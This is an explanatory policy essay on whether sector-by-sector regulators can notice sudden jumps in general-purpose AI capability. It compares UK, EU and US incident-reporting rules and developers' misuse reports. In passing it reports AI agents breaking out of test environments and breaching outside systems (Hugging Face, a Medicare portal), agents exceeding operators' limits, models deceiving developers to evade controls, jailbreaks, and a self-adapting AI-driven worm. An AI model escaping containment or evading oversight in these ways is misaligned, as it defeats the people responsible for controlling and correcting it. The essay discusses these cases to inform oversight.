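# Whether sector-by-sector regulators can notice risks from general-purpose AI

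## Sector regulators, general-purpose models and what it takes to notice a risk

Most governments regulate business by sector. A bank answers to a financial regulator, a heart monitor manufacturer to a medical one, a telephone company to a communications regulator, and anyone who keeps files on people to a privacy or data protection authority. Each regulator has its own staff and legal powers and receives its own reports. General-purpose AI models are used across sectors. One model can draft a bank's letters, summarise a patient's notes and answer a telephone company's customers, and it can also help a fraudster attack all three. If the model becomes much better at something within a few weeks, the change reaches every sector at about the same time, but each regulator sees only what happens in its own. Can regulators in that position notice the change?

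### What each regulator is for

Financial regulators police money laundering and try to keep banks solvent and customers fairly treated. Medical regulators decide whether drugs and devices are safe enough to sell, and follow up when one injures somebody. Communications regulators oversee telephone networks, broadcasting, the radio spectrum and, in some countries, online safety. Privacy regulators oversee what organisations do with personal data.

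| Field | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (national banks) | Financial Conduct Authority | European Central Bank (largest euro-area banks) |
| Medicine | Food and Drug Administration | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | European Medicines Agency (medicines; national authorities oversee devices) |
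| Communications | Federal Communications Commission | Ofcom | Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (a forum of national regulators) |
| Personal data | Federal Trade Commission (through its consumer protection powers) | Information Commissioner's Office | European Data Protection Board (coordinates national authorities) |

The table simplifies the actual arrangements. The United States has no general data protection authority at federal level, and in Europe national bodies do most of the daily supervision. Privacy is also not quite a sector. In oral evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026), William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office called the office a "whole-economy regulator", whose remit extends from model training to phone apps wherever personal data are involved. Andrew Breeze of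 Ofcom, by contrast, described Ofcom as a sectoral regulator that deals with AI only at the "deployment and use-case level". When the chair asked about gaps between the regulators, Breeze could not immediately think of one, but said that some new products, including chatbots and image generators, did not fall squarely within Ofcom's online safety remit.

Dividing regulation by field is older than AI and makes a good deal of sense. Judging whether an infusion pump is safe takes different training from judging whether a bank is solvent, and a regulator that has supervised the same firms for decades knows whom to contact. Breeze told the committee that if AI resembles electricity, it belongs with the technologies that governments mostly leave to the regulators of the fields they affect, but that it may need its own regulator if it resembles pharmaceuticals.

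So far governments have mostly acted on the electricity view. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked at nineteen countries and the EU, none of them home to a developer of the most advanced models. They found 144 public bodies with some part in governing general-purpose AI. Close to four in five existed before they took on the task, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. Computer Weekly reported in February 2026 that at least 13 UK regulators had remits relating to AI and that none was dedicated to it. In the United States, the White House used its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to ask Congress not to create any new federal rulemaking body for AI, and to rely on existing regulators with subject expertise.

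Much of the law that sector regulators enforce does not mention AI. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compared 684 US federal AI documents, some of them only proposals, with 272 experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector is. The documents covered finance and healthcare comparatively little, although the experts rated both as highly vulnerable. This does not prove a gap, because the sample excludes the ordinary banking and medical law that may already apply. But it suggests that if a regulator in either field notices a change in AI, it may well do so through a report designed for another purpose.

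### What a general-purpose model is

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and that other firms build into their products. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines it similarly, as a model that is trained on a large amount of data, shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of tasks competently, and can be built into many different systems.

Broadly, a developer trains a model once, at great expense, and other companies build products on it. A company that sells booking assistants to clinics writes software that sends each patient's request to the developer's model over the internet, along with some instructions and perhaps the clinic's diary, and shows the patient the reply. A bank's complaints software may be sending its own requests to the same model. Both products get their ability to follow speech or write a plausible letter from the model they share.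 When the developer replaces that model with a better one, both products can change without their makers changing any code. As Schwab and colleagues put it, every system built on a model inherits the abilities the model gained in training, and no single application shows them all.

That account is slightly too simple. A product's maker can block abilities it does not want, so the booking assistant should not normally forge a passport. The model's abilities may also not all be known at the end of training. Wei and Heim (2025) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that new ones may appear unexpectedly after release.

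A model's abilities can also reach a sector from outside, and this route matters more for fraud. A criminal can use AI to imitate a customer's voice over the phone even if the bank uses no AI. The bank's regulator could inspect every AI system the bank runs and still know nothing about the criminal's tool. The term "capability jump" covers both routes and means a marked rise, within weeks or months, in what a model or a class of cheap AI tools can do.

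### A running example

Here is an invented case. In early March a developer updates its general-purpose model. The new version can imitate a person's voice from a few seconds of recording, and it can produce pictures of driving licences and utility bills that pass an online identity check. Either costs a few pence. The old version did both badly. Over the next five weeks:

- a bank finds three accounts whose holders it cannot trace, and hears from a customer who denies making the call that emptied her savings account;
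- a clinic takes two calls from people who sound like patients and want their records sent to a new address;
- a telephone company moves three customers' numbers to new SIM cards at the request of callers who were not the customers;
- a data protection authority receives three complaints from people whose names and birth dates have turned up on accounts they never opened.

The four counts add up to twelve events. None of the counts would stand out on its own, because organisations of this kind see a few odd cases in any quarter. Nobody in the story knows that all twelve events have the same cause.

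### Four steps, and how each can fail

To notice what happened in March, people have to record an event, attribute it to a capability, connect it with events in other sectors, and tell someone with the power to act. Any one of these four steps can fail even if the other three would have worked.

The first step in noticing a risk is recording events, which depends on which events count as worth recording. From here on, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim use "incident" more broadly to include near misses, as does the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions and shows that those of the OECD and the EU AI Act mostly require harm that has actually happened. Laws aimed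 at developers add narrower tests.

In the clinic's second call, the receptionist finds the call odd, hangs up and rings the patient on the number in the file, so no records leave the building. A good recording might have shown that the voice was fake, and a capable regulator might have been ready to listen, but nobody writes anything down, and nobody has to. A trigger is the fact that makes a report compulsory, such as a data breach, an outage, an injury or a suspicious payment, and the receptionist has prevented one. Schwab and colleagues describe the same gap in AI reporting duties that run through older regimes. They explain that an AI failure with no breach, outage or suspicious transaction may activate no duty, however bad its consequences. They found no binding duty to report a near miss anywhere in their sample.

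Nobody has a good figure for how much is missed this way for AI. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, so a system that collected reports only of serious injuries would miss nearly all of them. They also cite a European Commission poll in which consumers who had reported product problems went to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time. People who have lost their savings to fraud may be more willing to complain than people with faulty products, but the poll is a reason not to treat the number of complaints a regulator receives as a count of what happened.

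Attribution means establishing that AI, a particular capability or a particular model played a part in an event. Suppose the bank reports the emptied savings account at once, the report goes into a database that all regulators share, and an official with full powers reads it that afternoon. The report describes a thief who knew the customer's details and sounded like the customer on the phone. The official sees this as another case of impersonation, because nobody kept the audio and nobody can tell whether the voice was cloned or belonged to a good mimic or a dishonest relative.

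How exact the attribution must be depends on what the official wants to do. The official can warn every bank knowing only that cheap voice imitation now works. But to get a developer to restrict its model, someone will have to show which model made the voice, and a recording of a phone call may not be enough.

Now suppose the bank and the telephone company both keep their recordings and correctly conclude that the voices were synthetic. The bank tells the financial regulator, and the telephone company tells the communications regulator. Each regulator reminds its own firms to check callers more carefully, and neither learns that the other had the same trouble in the same month. Only a connection between the regulators is missing here, so each mistakes a general change for a problem confined to its own sector.

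Sometimes a conversation would be enough to connect them. Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom shares an office with the Information Commissioner's Office and talks to it very regularly. But officials are likely to mention three odd SIM swaps only if they already suspect that the swaps matter. A more systematic method is to pool the reports of several regulators and look for patterns, but fragmented reporting makes the data hard to combine. Wei and Heim give the example of cybersecurity, where 22 US federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. A more basic difficulty is how to count the harm when one model causes it across many separate deployments. The right number in the running example could be twelve, four or one, and Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such harm as an open problem.

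Finally, imagine that an analyst at a government research institute collects all twelve cases, recognises the capability and writes it up within a week, but her institute can only publish the finding. This is common. Schwab and colleagues found bodies for evaluating AI in eleven jurisdictions, but only the EU has one that can act on what it finds, the European AI Office. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models with the voluntary cooperation of their developers, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stresses that the institute is not a regulator.

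A regulator can act on a risk without having power over the model, though. A financial regulator can press banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, whoever built the tool that imitates it. The analyst's finding might do more good if it went to that regulator rather than to the developer. It is less obvious who should receive a finding about forged identity papers, which can turn up anywhere that people open accounts.

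### Three answers

There are three main answers to whether sector regulators can notice a capability jump. The first is that they can, because any harm will occur in some sector, and there is usually a regulator who knows that sector. The second is that only a body that oversees the model's developer can, because the change happens in the model and its effects spread across sectors. The third is that sector regulators can if a common body combines their reports.

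Official documents do not fit these positions neatly, partly because most of them are about who should make rules, not who would notice a risk. The White House comes closest to trusting existing regulators, but its framework also calls for national security agencies to have the technical capacity to understand what the most advanced models can do. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee leans towards detecting risks at the developer, since the gaps it lists in UK law include the lack of statutory access to models and of compulsory incident reporting. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the report that followed the hearings, complains that many regulators deal with some AI harms while no single body coordinates them, and calls for a new regulator.

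The answers part on four points, and all of them are at least partly matters of fact:

- What reports record. If the bank's report has no place for a synthetic voice, the financial regulator cannot find one there, and neither can a common body that receives a copy.
- Whether there is one cause to be found. The running example has one because it was invented that way. A real rise in fraud across four fields might have four causes, or it might come from a dozen cheap tools that improved at about the same time, in which case inspecting one developer would explain little.
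- How early the signal comes. The developer could have tested for voice imitation before the March update, whereas the bank learned of it from a customer who had already lost her savings. On the other hand, a developer may not know what criminals do with a model once they have downloaded their own copy.
- Whether joining reports works in practice. Agencies would have to be legally free to share what they hold, in a form that others can use, and soon enough for a pattern from March to reach someone while it still matters.

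## The view that existing regulators can notice, because harm appears in their sectors

The case for existing regulators is that they already know the sectors where harm appears and have powers there. If a caller uses a cloned voice to empty someone's bank account, the bank's regulator can demand the bank's records and penalise it. The regulator also has a fair idea of how much impersonation fraud banks suffer in an ordinary month. A new AI agency would start without that knowledge and might need years to acquire it.

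The case also assumes that AI mostly causes familiar harms by new means. *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024), by Australia's Productivity Commission, an independent government adviser, describes many of the potential harms as "old wine in new bottles", which existing laws on matters such as privacy, consumer protection and negligence already deal with. It discusses a concern raised during the EU's work on its AI Act, that AI could generate inaudible sounds to keep truck drivers at the wheel for too long. Australia already caps truck drivers' hours, so the practice would be illegal there whatever technology produced the sound. The Commission used the example to discuss what the law covers, but it also shows how a regulator could notice the harm. An inspector who checks the driver's hours will catch the overlong shift without knowing that the sound exists.

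The wide reach of general-purpose models can help a sector regulator. In the invented case of the March update, one bank had four odd events, too few to stand out. But fraudsters everywhere got the new version at the same time, and a financial regulator supervises many banks. If 200 banks had four extra cases each, the regulator could see from the 800 cases that something had changed, without hearing from the clinic or the telephone company. This works only if the banks report such cases and somebody adds them up.

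The Commission is wary of writing rules for a general-purpose model in advance, because nobody yet knows most of its uses or harms. It says effective regulation "requires patience, to wait to see what uses actually develop". Waiting is reasonable if the harm grows slowly and somebody is watching for it, but less so for a capability that reaches every bank within five weeks. The Commission was writing in January 2024 about the AI of that time, and Australian policy may since have moved away from its advice. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of the House of Lords said in July 2026 that Australia was going to adopt mandatory AI standards, and asked whether Britain would follow.

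### The UK's sector-led approach

British ministers have repeatedly defended the view. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister responsible for AI, called the UK's regime "primarily sector-led" in evidence to the inquiry behind the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said a firm has the same legal responsibilities whether it uses AI or linear regression, a standard statistical technique.

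Baroness Lloyd, another minister, argued in a Lords debate on 4 June that regulators "understand well the sectors they are regulating", including the risks to consumers and the particular ways firms there use AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government therefore wants to regulate most AI at the "point of use" rather than where developers build it. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, supported giving existing regulators a common set of principles and opposed a single AI regulator. The White House's framework for Congress takes a similar position.

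The regulators were more guarded. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it had "a good grasp of the things that are happening in our sectors". Ofcom employs around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, but it oversees about 150,000 online services. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office said his office had the powers it needed over personal data, and would soon be able to order technical reports and compel witnesses. He accepted that questions remained about foundation models, another name for general-purpose models.

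The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget had stood at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, described as a 35% cut over ten years. She considered healthcare well regulated and social security much less so, and gave the example of the tax authority using AI to find people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, they had not left permanently. Harm may well appear in some sector, as the argument requires, but the regulator there may have too little money or too much to cover to notice it.

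Narayan's best evidence that the approach works was that the government had found a gap in the Online Safety Act. The Act covers services where users meet other users, search services and pornography providers, but some AI chatbots are none of these. Ministers asked Parliament for powers to bring the remaining chatbots in. This supports the approach only to a limited extent, because the gap was in a statute and Narayan credited its discovery to conversations across Parliament, not to a pattern in any regulator's reports. When Chi Onwurah, an MP, asked whether anyone had completed a review of gaps in AI regulation as a whole, Narayan replied that he had "not seen a single look" of that kind. He also could not say whether regulators outside his department had reviewed their own fields.

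The approach was still in place at the start of December 2026. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government's reply on 20 November stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, and that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November that international principles should come before a domestic bill. There is no timetable for a bill.

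But the UK is no longer a pure example of the view, if it ever was. In a letter to another committee in September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. In October, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers had added a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The government would have less use for this power if it were sure its sector regulators would notice everything.

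### Why a supervisor's guidance carries weight

The better evidence for this view comes from finance. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions and found 21 financial-sector provisions that bear on general-purpose AI, in documents from the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, the UK, Israel and India. All 21 are soft law, meaning guidance or recommendations that create no statutory duty, but the researchers coded 15 of them as enforceable.

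They attribute this to the existing relationship between supervisors and banks. A bank is already registered with its supervisor and talks to it routinely, and the supervisor already has a mandate to prevent the harm the guidance addresses. A bank that ignores the guidance can expect a question about it at the next meeting. The legal basis hardly seems to matter. Israel's document is based on money-laundering law, the Emirati one on consumer protection, and the British one on operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep running through disruption. India's document contributes none of the 15 because it came from an advisory committee that doesn't supervise anyone.

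The researchers coded a recommendation as enforceable if the body that issued it has enforcement powers, so the figure of 15 out of 21 reflects what supervisors could do, not how many banks complied. There is some evidence about compliance from outside finance. A Chilean expert told the researchers that industry at first resisted the national consumer agency's recommendation to be open about AI, but that chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI.

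Supervisors' relationships with firms help them notice harm because they can ask the firms questions. Suppose an official at the financial regulator hears about the customer who denied making the call in March. She can ring ten other banks that week and find out whether they have had similar calls. She needs no new law, and the banks have good reason to answer. Under South Korea's guidelines for the financial sector, firms should go further and, without waiting to be asked, immediately report any AI incident that has happened or may happen and could grow into a risk to the financial system. Including incidents that may happen brings in some near misses. However, the guidelines are voluntary, with no deadline and no penalty for failing to report.

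Mature financial rules also require firms to group their incidents and look for common root causes, a requirement that Schwab and colleagues found in none of the AI instruments they studied. The bank in the running example would have to compare its three untraceable accounts with the emptied savings account and ask whether one change explained all four. Banks employ staff to do this kind of analysis, which is close to what noticing a capability jump requires.

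It may still miss the jump. These rules cover operational resilience, so a fraud in which every system works as designed may not count as an incident. Each bank also looks only at its own cases, and may correctly conclude that the root cause is its weak telephone checks. Those checks would be worth fixing, but no one would learn from that conclusion that voice cloning had become cheap.

Supervisors' authority over the organisations they supervise makes them effective but also limits their reach. Schwab and colleagues found that the enforceable sector provisions all apply to AI systems running inside supervised organisations, while the few that examine a model itself are not enforceable. The enforceable provisions therefore don't cover an AI tool that only criminals use.

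### Adapting an old reporting channel

Existing triggers for reporting can miss AI failures, but a regulator can change the trigger without changing the rest of the reporting channel, as Israel's Money Laundering and Terror Financing Prohibition Authority has done. The authority receives reports from financial bodies that suspect a crime. It has published a list of warning signs in which, according to Schwab and colleagues, it tells those bodies to file a report when suspicion arises through the use of generative AI or deepfakes (realistic fake audio, video or images). The instruction covers both the institution's own dealings and its customers' conduct.

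Suppose a clerk at an Israeli bank receives a driving licence that looks computer-generated. The clerk files the usual kind of report with the usual authority, and AI is now a recognised reason for suspicion. The authority can later retrieve the AI-related reports as a group. If ten banks file such reports in April, up from one in February, an analyst can see the rise without rereading thousands of reports to guess which involved AI. India has done something similar on a smaller scale by including AI-assisted attacks among the events that organisations must report to its national computer emergency team within six hours.

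This fix is probably the best practical argument for the sector view. It needs no new agency, and it deals with part of the attribution problem, since someone close to the event has to say why they suspected AI. How well it works is less clear, because Schwab and colleagues studied what the instruments require, not what firms then file.

A report also depends on someone becoming suspicious, so the number of reports could fall as forgeries get better and harder to spot. The number could rise after the authority publishes its warning signs, because clerks have started looking for them. To use the monthly count as a measure of what AI can do, an analyst would have to check some accounts that nobody had found suspicious.

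### Seeing the effect but not the cause

The main objection is that a sector regulator sees the effects of a jump in AI capability but not the jump itself. The law firm Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* lists as a difficulty that foundation models cross all sectors. Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty in their sample covers only what a single organisation controls, and that nobody has the job of combining the reports. They found one provision that tells a supervisor to form an overall picture of the models its licensees use, but it covers a single sector and relies on voluntary reports.

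Defenders of sector regulation can reply that a regulator can often act without knowing what caused a harm. If accounts are being emptied after phone calls, the financial regulator can tell banks to call customers back on the number on file. That helps whether the caller used a cloned voice, hired a good mimic or bought stolen security answers. Similarly, the US Treasury did not need to name a model when it alerted banks to deepfakes.

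This is a good reply, and for a bank's customers it may be all that matters, but it is weaker when the right defence depends on the cause. New security questions would help against stolen answers but not against a cloned voice that gets past a voice check. A warning that doesn't identify the cause also does little for other sectors. A financial regulator that knows only that telephone fraud is up has no particular reason to call the medical regulator, but it would have an obvious one if it knew that voices had become cheap to copy. Without that knowledge, it has noticed a consequence of the jump in one field, which does not help a clinic's receptionist prepare.

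Speed is a further problem. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he worried about offenders automating faster than the people defending against them. The government has set up a fund to build regulators' AI skills, but when it wrote to 19 regulators in January 2026, it asked each for a plan to enable safe innovation with AI. Parallel Parliament's record of Lloyd's speech contains no mention of a request that they watch for sudden changes in what AI can do.

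### What would count as evidence

Researchers could test this view by comparing dates. If it is right, there should be cases in which a sector regulator's own reports rose above their usual level, its staff noticed, and it warned firms before a developer, a research institute or a newspaper had told it what was happening. One such case would prove little, because a regulator that issues warnings every month will eventually be first. A fair test would also count the warnings that came to nothing.

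The view would be weaker if regulators regularly learned of jumps in AI capability from somebody else. Lloyd's account suggests that this happened with the best-known jump of 2026. She told the Lords that Anthropic, an AI developer, had announced a significant step up in hacking ability with its model Mythos, that the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were monitoring it, and that the government had given further guidance to businesses and regulators.

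Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). An existing reporting channel can evidently detect a change of that size. But the centre is not a sector regulator. It receives reports from public bodies and private companies of every kind, and those reports had already been sorted by whether AI was involved.

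The strongest evidence against this view would be a jump that did serious harm across several fields while every regulator's own count stayed within its normal range. Better staff and closer relationships with firms would not have helped, because each regulator would have read its own figures correctly. To find such a case, someone would have to compare several regulators' records for the same months, and those records would need enough detail to show a common cause.

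## The view that only oversight of the developer can see a capability jump

In the invented case of the March update, the developer could have tested for the jump before release. It could have collected short recordings from 100 volunteers, had the old and new versions imitate each voice, and run the imitations through the kind of voice check that banks use. If the old version had passed 4 times and the new one 70, the developer would have known about the jump before anyone lost money.

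Model-level oversight means rules and inspections aimed at a model's developer, whatever sectors use the model. The basic argument for it is that every product inherits its model's abilities, and only the developer can examine them at the source. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and safety tuning, but they can turn up wherever people can reach the model, so a regulator that acts on the images is acting late. In their survey, prohibitions concerned what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement usually has to wait for harm.

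### What developers see in their logs

A test before release finds only what the tester thinks to look for. A developer might spend months testing a model's hacking and biology skills and never check whether it can forge a driving licence. But when a developer runs a model on its own servers, every request passes through them, including requests from other companies' products. The bank can trace the theft from the emptied savings account only as far as a convincing voice on the telephone. The developer's logs might contain the request that produced the voice, and the request for a forged licence that the same user made an hour later. That would make it much easier to attribute the theft to a capability and connect it with events elsewhere.

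Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how much one developer can see. It describes operations that the company's investigators stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include hacking, fraud, surveillance and weapons. Several cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment for not leaking it. With help from Anthropic's model Claude, they attacked organisations in quite different fields:

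- from a technology provider they took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records;
- at an airline they got into systems holding tens of millions of passenger records;
- at an energy company they claimed to be able to control the current in customers' home car chargers;
- they also broke into a French retail chain, using access to Claude that they had stolen from another victim.

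An aviation regulator and an energy regulator would each have seen one break-in. A data protection authority might have heard about several, but a breach report does not necessarily show that the intruders used an AI model, let alone the same one. Anthropic could see that the affiliates belonged to one operation even though they used different tools.

Earlier reports give similar examples. Anthropic (2025) described an AI-powered shop for stolen card details, a romance scam bot and a service that made synthetic identities, which combine real and invented personal details. According to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*, the company also found an extortion campaign that had hit at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian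 scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had banned the accounts of a Cambodian operation that ran romance, fake investment and bogus police scams. The victims of those scams might well have complained to different agencies.

Anthropic describes something close to a capability jump, though catching misuse is not the same as noticing one. In November 2025 it reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026 it had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse involved the company's most capable models. Anthropic points to publicly available software that takes a model through each stage of an attack. A test before release would probably have missed this change, because part of it came from what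 other people had built around the models.

Developers can also count harms that no sector regulator would see as separate events. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A medical regulator that hears about patients one at a time could not have produced that figure. However, such figures come from one-off research projects. To notice a sudden change, a developer would have to keep measuring with the same definitions.

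All these examples come from what the companies chose to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. It also says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but that doesn't mean the airline's regulator heard anything.

### What developers must report, and to whom

In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) found no US federal law that, as of the end of November, clearly required a company to report a breakout, in which an AI agent escapes its test environment. Four other laws, three of them from US states, required developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents.

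| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
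| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within fifteen days for serious harm to health or property.

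California's definition depends heavily on catastrophe. As Gomez and colleagues explain, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. In their reading, the only provision in either the Californian or the EU law that works without confirmed harm is California's provision on models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls.

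Under the AI Act, developers report to the European AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. In California, they report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), New York has set up an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce its act. A regulator of airlines or hospitals would normally hear of an incident only if one of these offices passed the report on. California's 24-hour warnings are a partial exception, because the developer must send them to whichever public authority is appropriate for the danger.

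In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) called the document the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the environments where developers test models.

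NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) has a much broader definition than the state laws. A "control incident" happens when an agent compromises its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. Actions that an operator or an attacker told the agent to take do not count, so the definition would exclude the March frauds, in which the model did what the fraudsters asked.

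Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, says the practices create channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the same three agencies. None of these agencies supervises banks, hospitals or telephone companies. One of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, so a bank that an AI agent had broken into should at least find out, and could then tell its own regulator.

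The White House has taken a firmer tone. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to work out how labs should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Hoefer describes the task force's interest as broader than the three agencies' because it includes jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. That interest comes closer to covering fraud, but whether a financial or medical regulator would see the reports depends on the process Michael designs.

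### Few events meet the definitions

Very few incidents have qualified for compulsory reporting under these rules. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California officials said the incident did not reach the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definitions. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but it is unclear whether it had to. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

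The twelve events in the running example would not qualify in California, because nobody died and one customer lost her savings. Even 1,000 such losses would fall far short of the $1 billion threshold, and they might not count as a single incident. More fundamentally, these laws require developers to report incidents, and a jump in capability is not an incident. A developer that saw its model go from 4 passes to 70 on the voice test would have learned the most useful fact in the example but would have no incident to report.

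A duty to test models and hand over the results would fit better. The EU imposes one on developers of the most powerful models. Schwab and colleagues found no other binding duty of this kind in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, which did not include the United States.

Gomez and colleagues examined how much it would help to have better definitions. They wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international attention and applied them to ten cases, mostly real and well documented. Severe, sudden events with a clear AI cause were easier to classify than harms that built up from many small events. In one case, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. No single image would have reached the severity threshold, and the case as a whole reached it only because another criterion let the researchers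 group incidents with a shared root cause and judge them together.

That criterion is the part of their work most relevant to capability jumps, because the root causes it covers include a shared capability. An official applying it could treat the twelve March events as one, much as financial firms already group their incidents by root cause. The researchers also suggest copying the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Similarly, AI developers would have to report any ability or behaviour on a short list as soon as they saw it.

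The test is small and its designers applied it themselves, so it is better evidence of where present definitions fail than of how well new ones would work. Legislators could still fix the narrow definitions by redrafting them, without giving up on model-level oversight, but they would have to accept more reports, many of them unimportant.

### The developer decides what to report

Even with a good definition, somebody at the developer has to decide that an event meets it. Gomez and colleagues call this problem detection asymmetry. For most types of AI incident, the early signs are visible almost only to developers, who have the least institutional incentive to report them. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but never learn whether anybody built it, so it cannot tell whether the harm was serious enough to report. Police who find the weapon can measure the harm, but they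 cannot see the conversation that led to it.

The incidents of summer 2026 suggest how long a developer may wait to report a problem when the decision is left to it. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

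Companies have understandable reasons to be cautious about reporting. Hoefer points out that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong conflict-of-interest standards.

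A developer may also miss what is in its own records. Chris Painter, president of METR, which evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The logs of a popular product pose a similar problem. Anthropic found that a group developing guided weapons in Yemen had split its work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. The attacker with stolen access to Claude went on using it for about three weeks.

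Some patterns never appear in a developer's logs. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered one of the ten cases, a set of influence campaigns funded by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Gomez and colleagues think developers would have missed these campaigns even if they had pooled everything they could see.

A supporter of model-level oversight can accept nearly all of this, since it supports compulsory reporting and giving inspectors access to the logs. Gomez and colleagues themselves take detection asymmetry as a reason to make reporting mandatory. An inspector would not have to wait for the developer to volunteer information, but she would still have to know what to look for. If she found 10,000 requests to imitate voices, she could not tell how many came from film studios and how many from thieves without also knowing what was happening at the banks.

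### Models that run where the developer cannot watch

Open-weight models are the hardest cases for model-level oversight because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, without sending any requests to the developer. Matias and Zhang conclude that reporting has to span the whole deployment supply chain, including the businesses that use a model as well as the one that trained it. They were more concerned by a demonstration in June 2026 than by the breakouts that summer. In that demonstration, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices.

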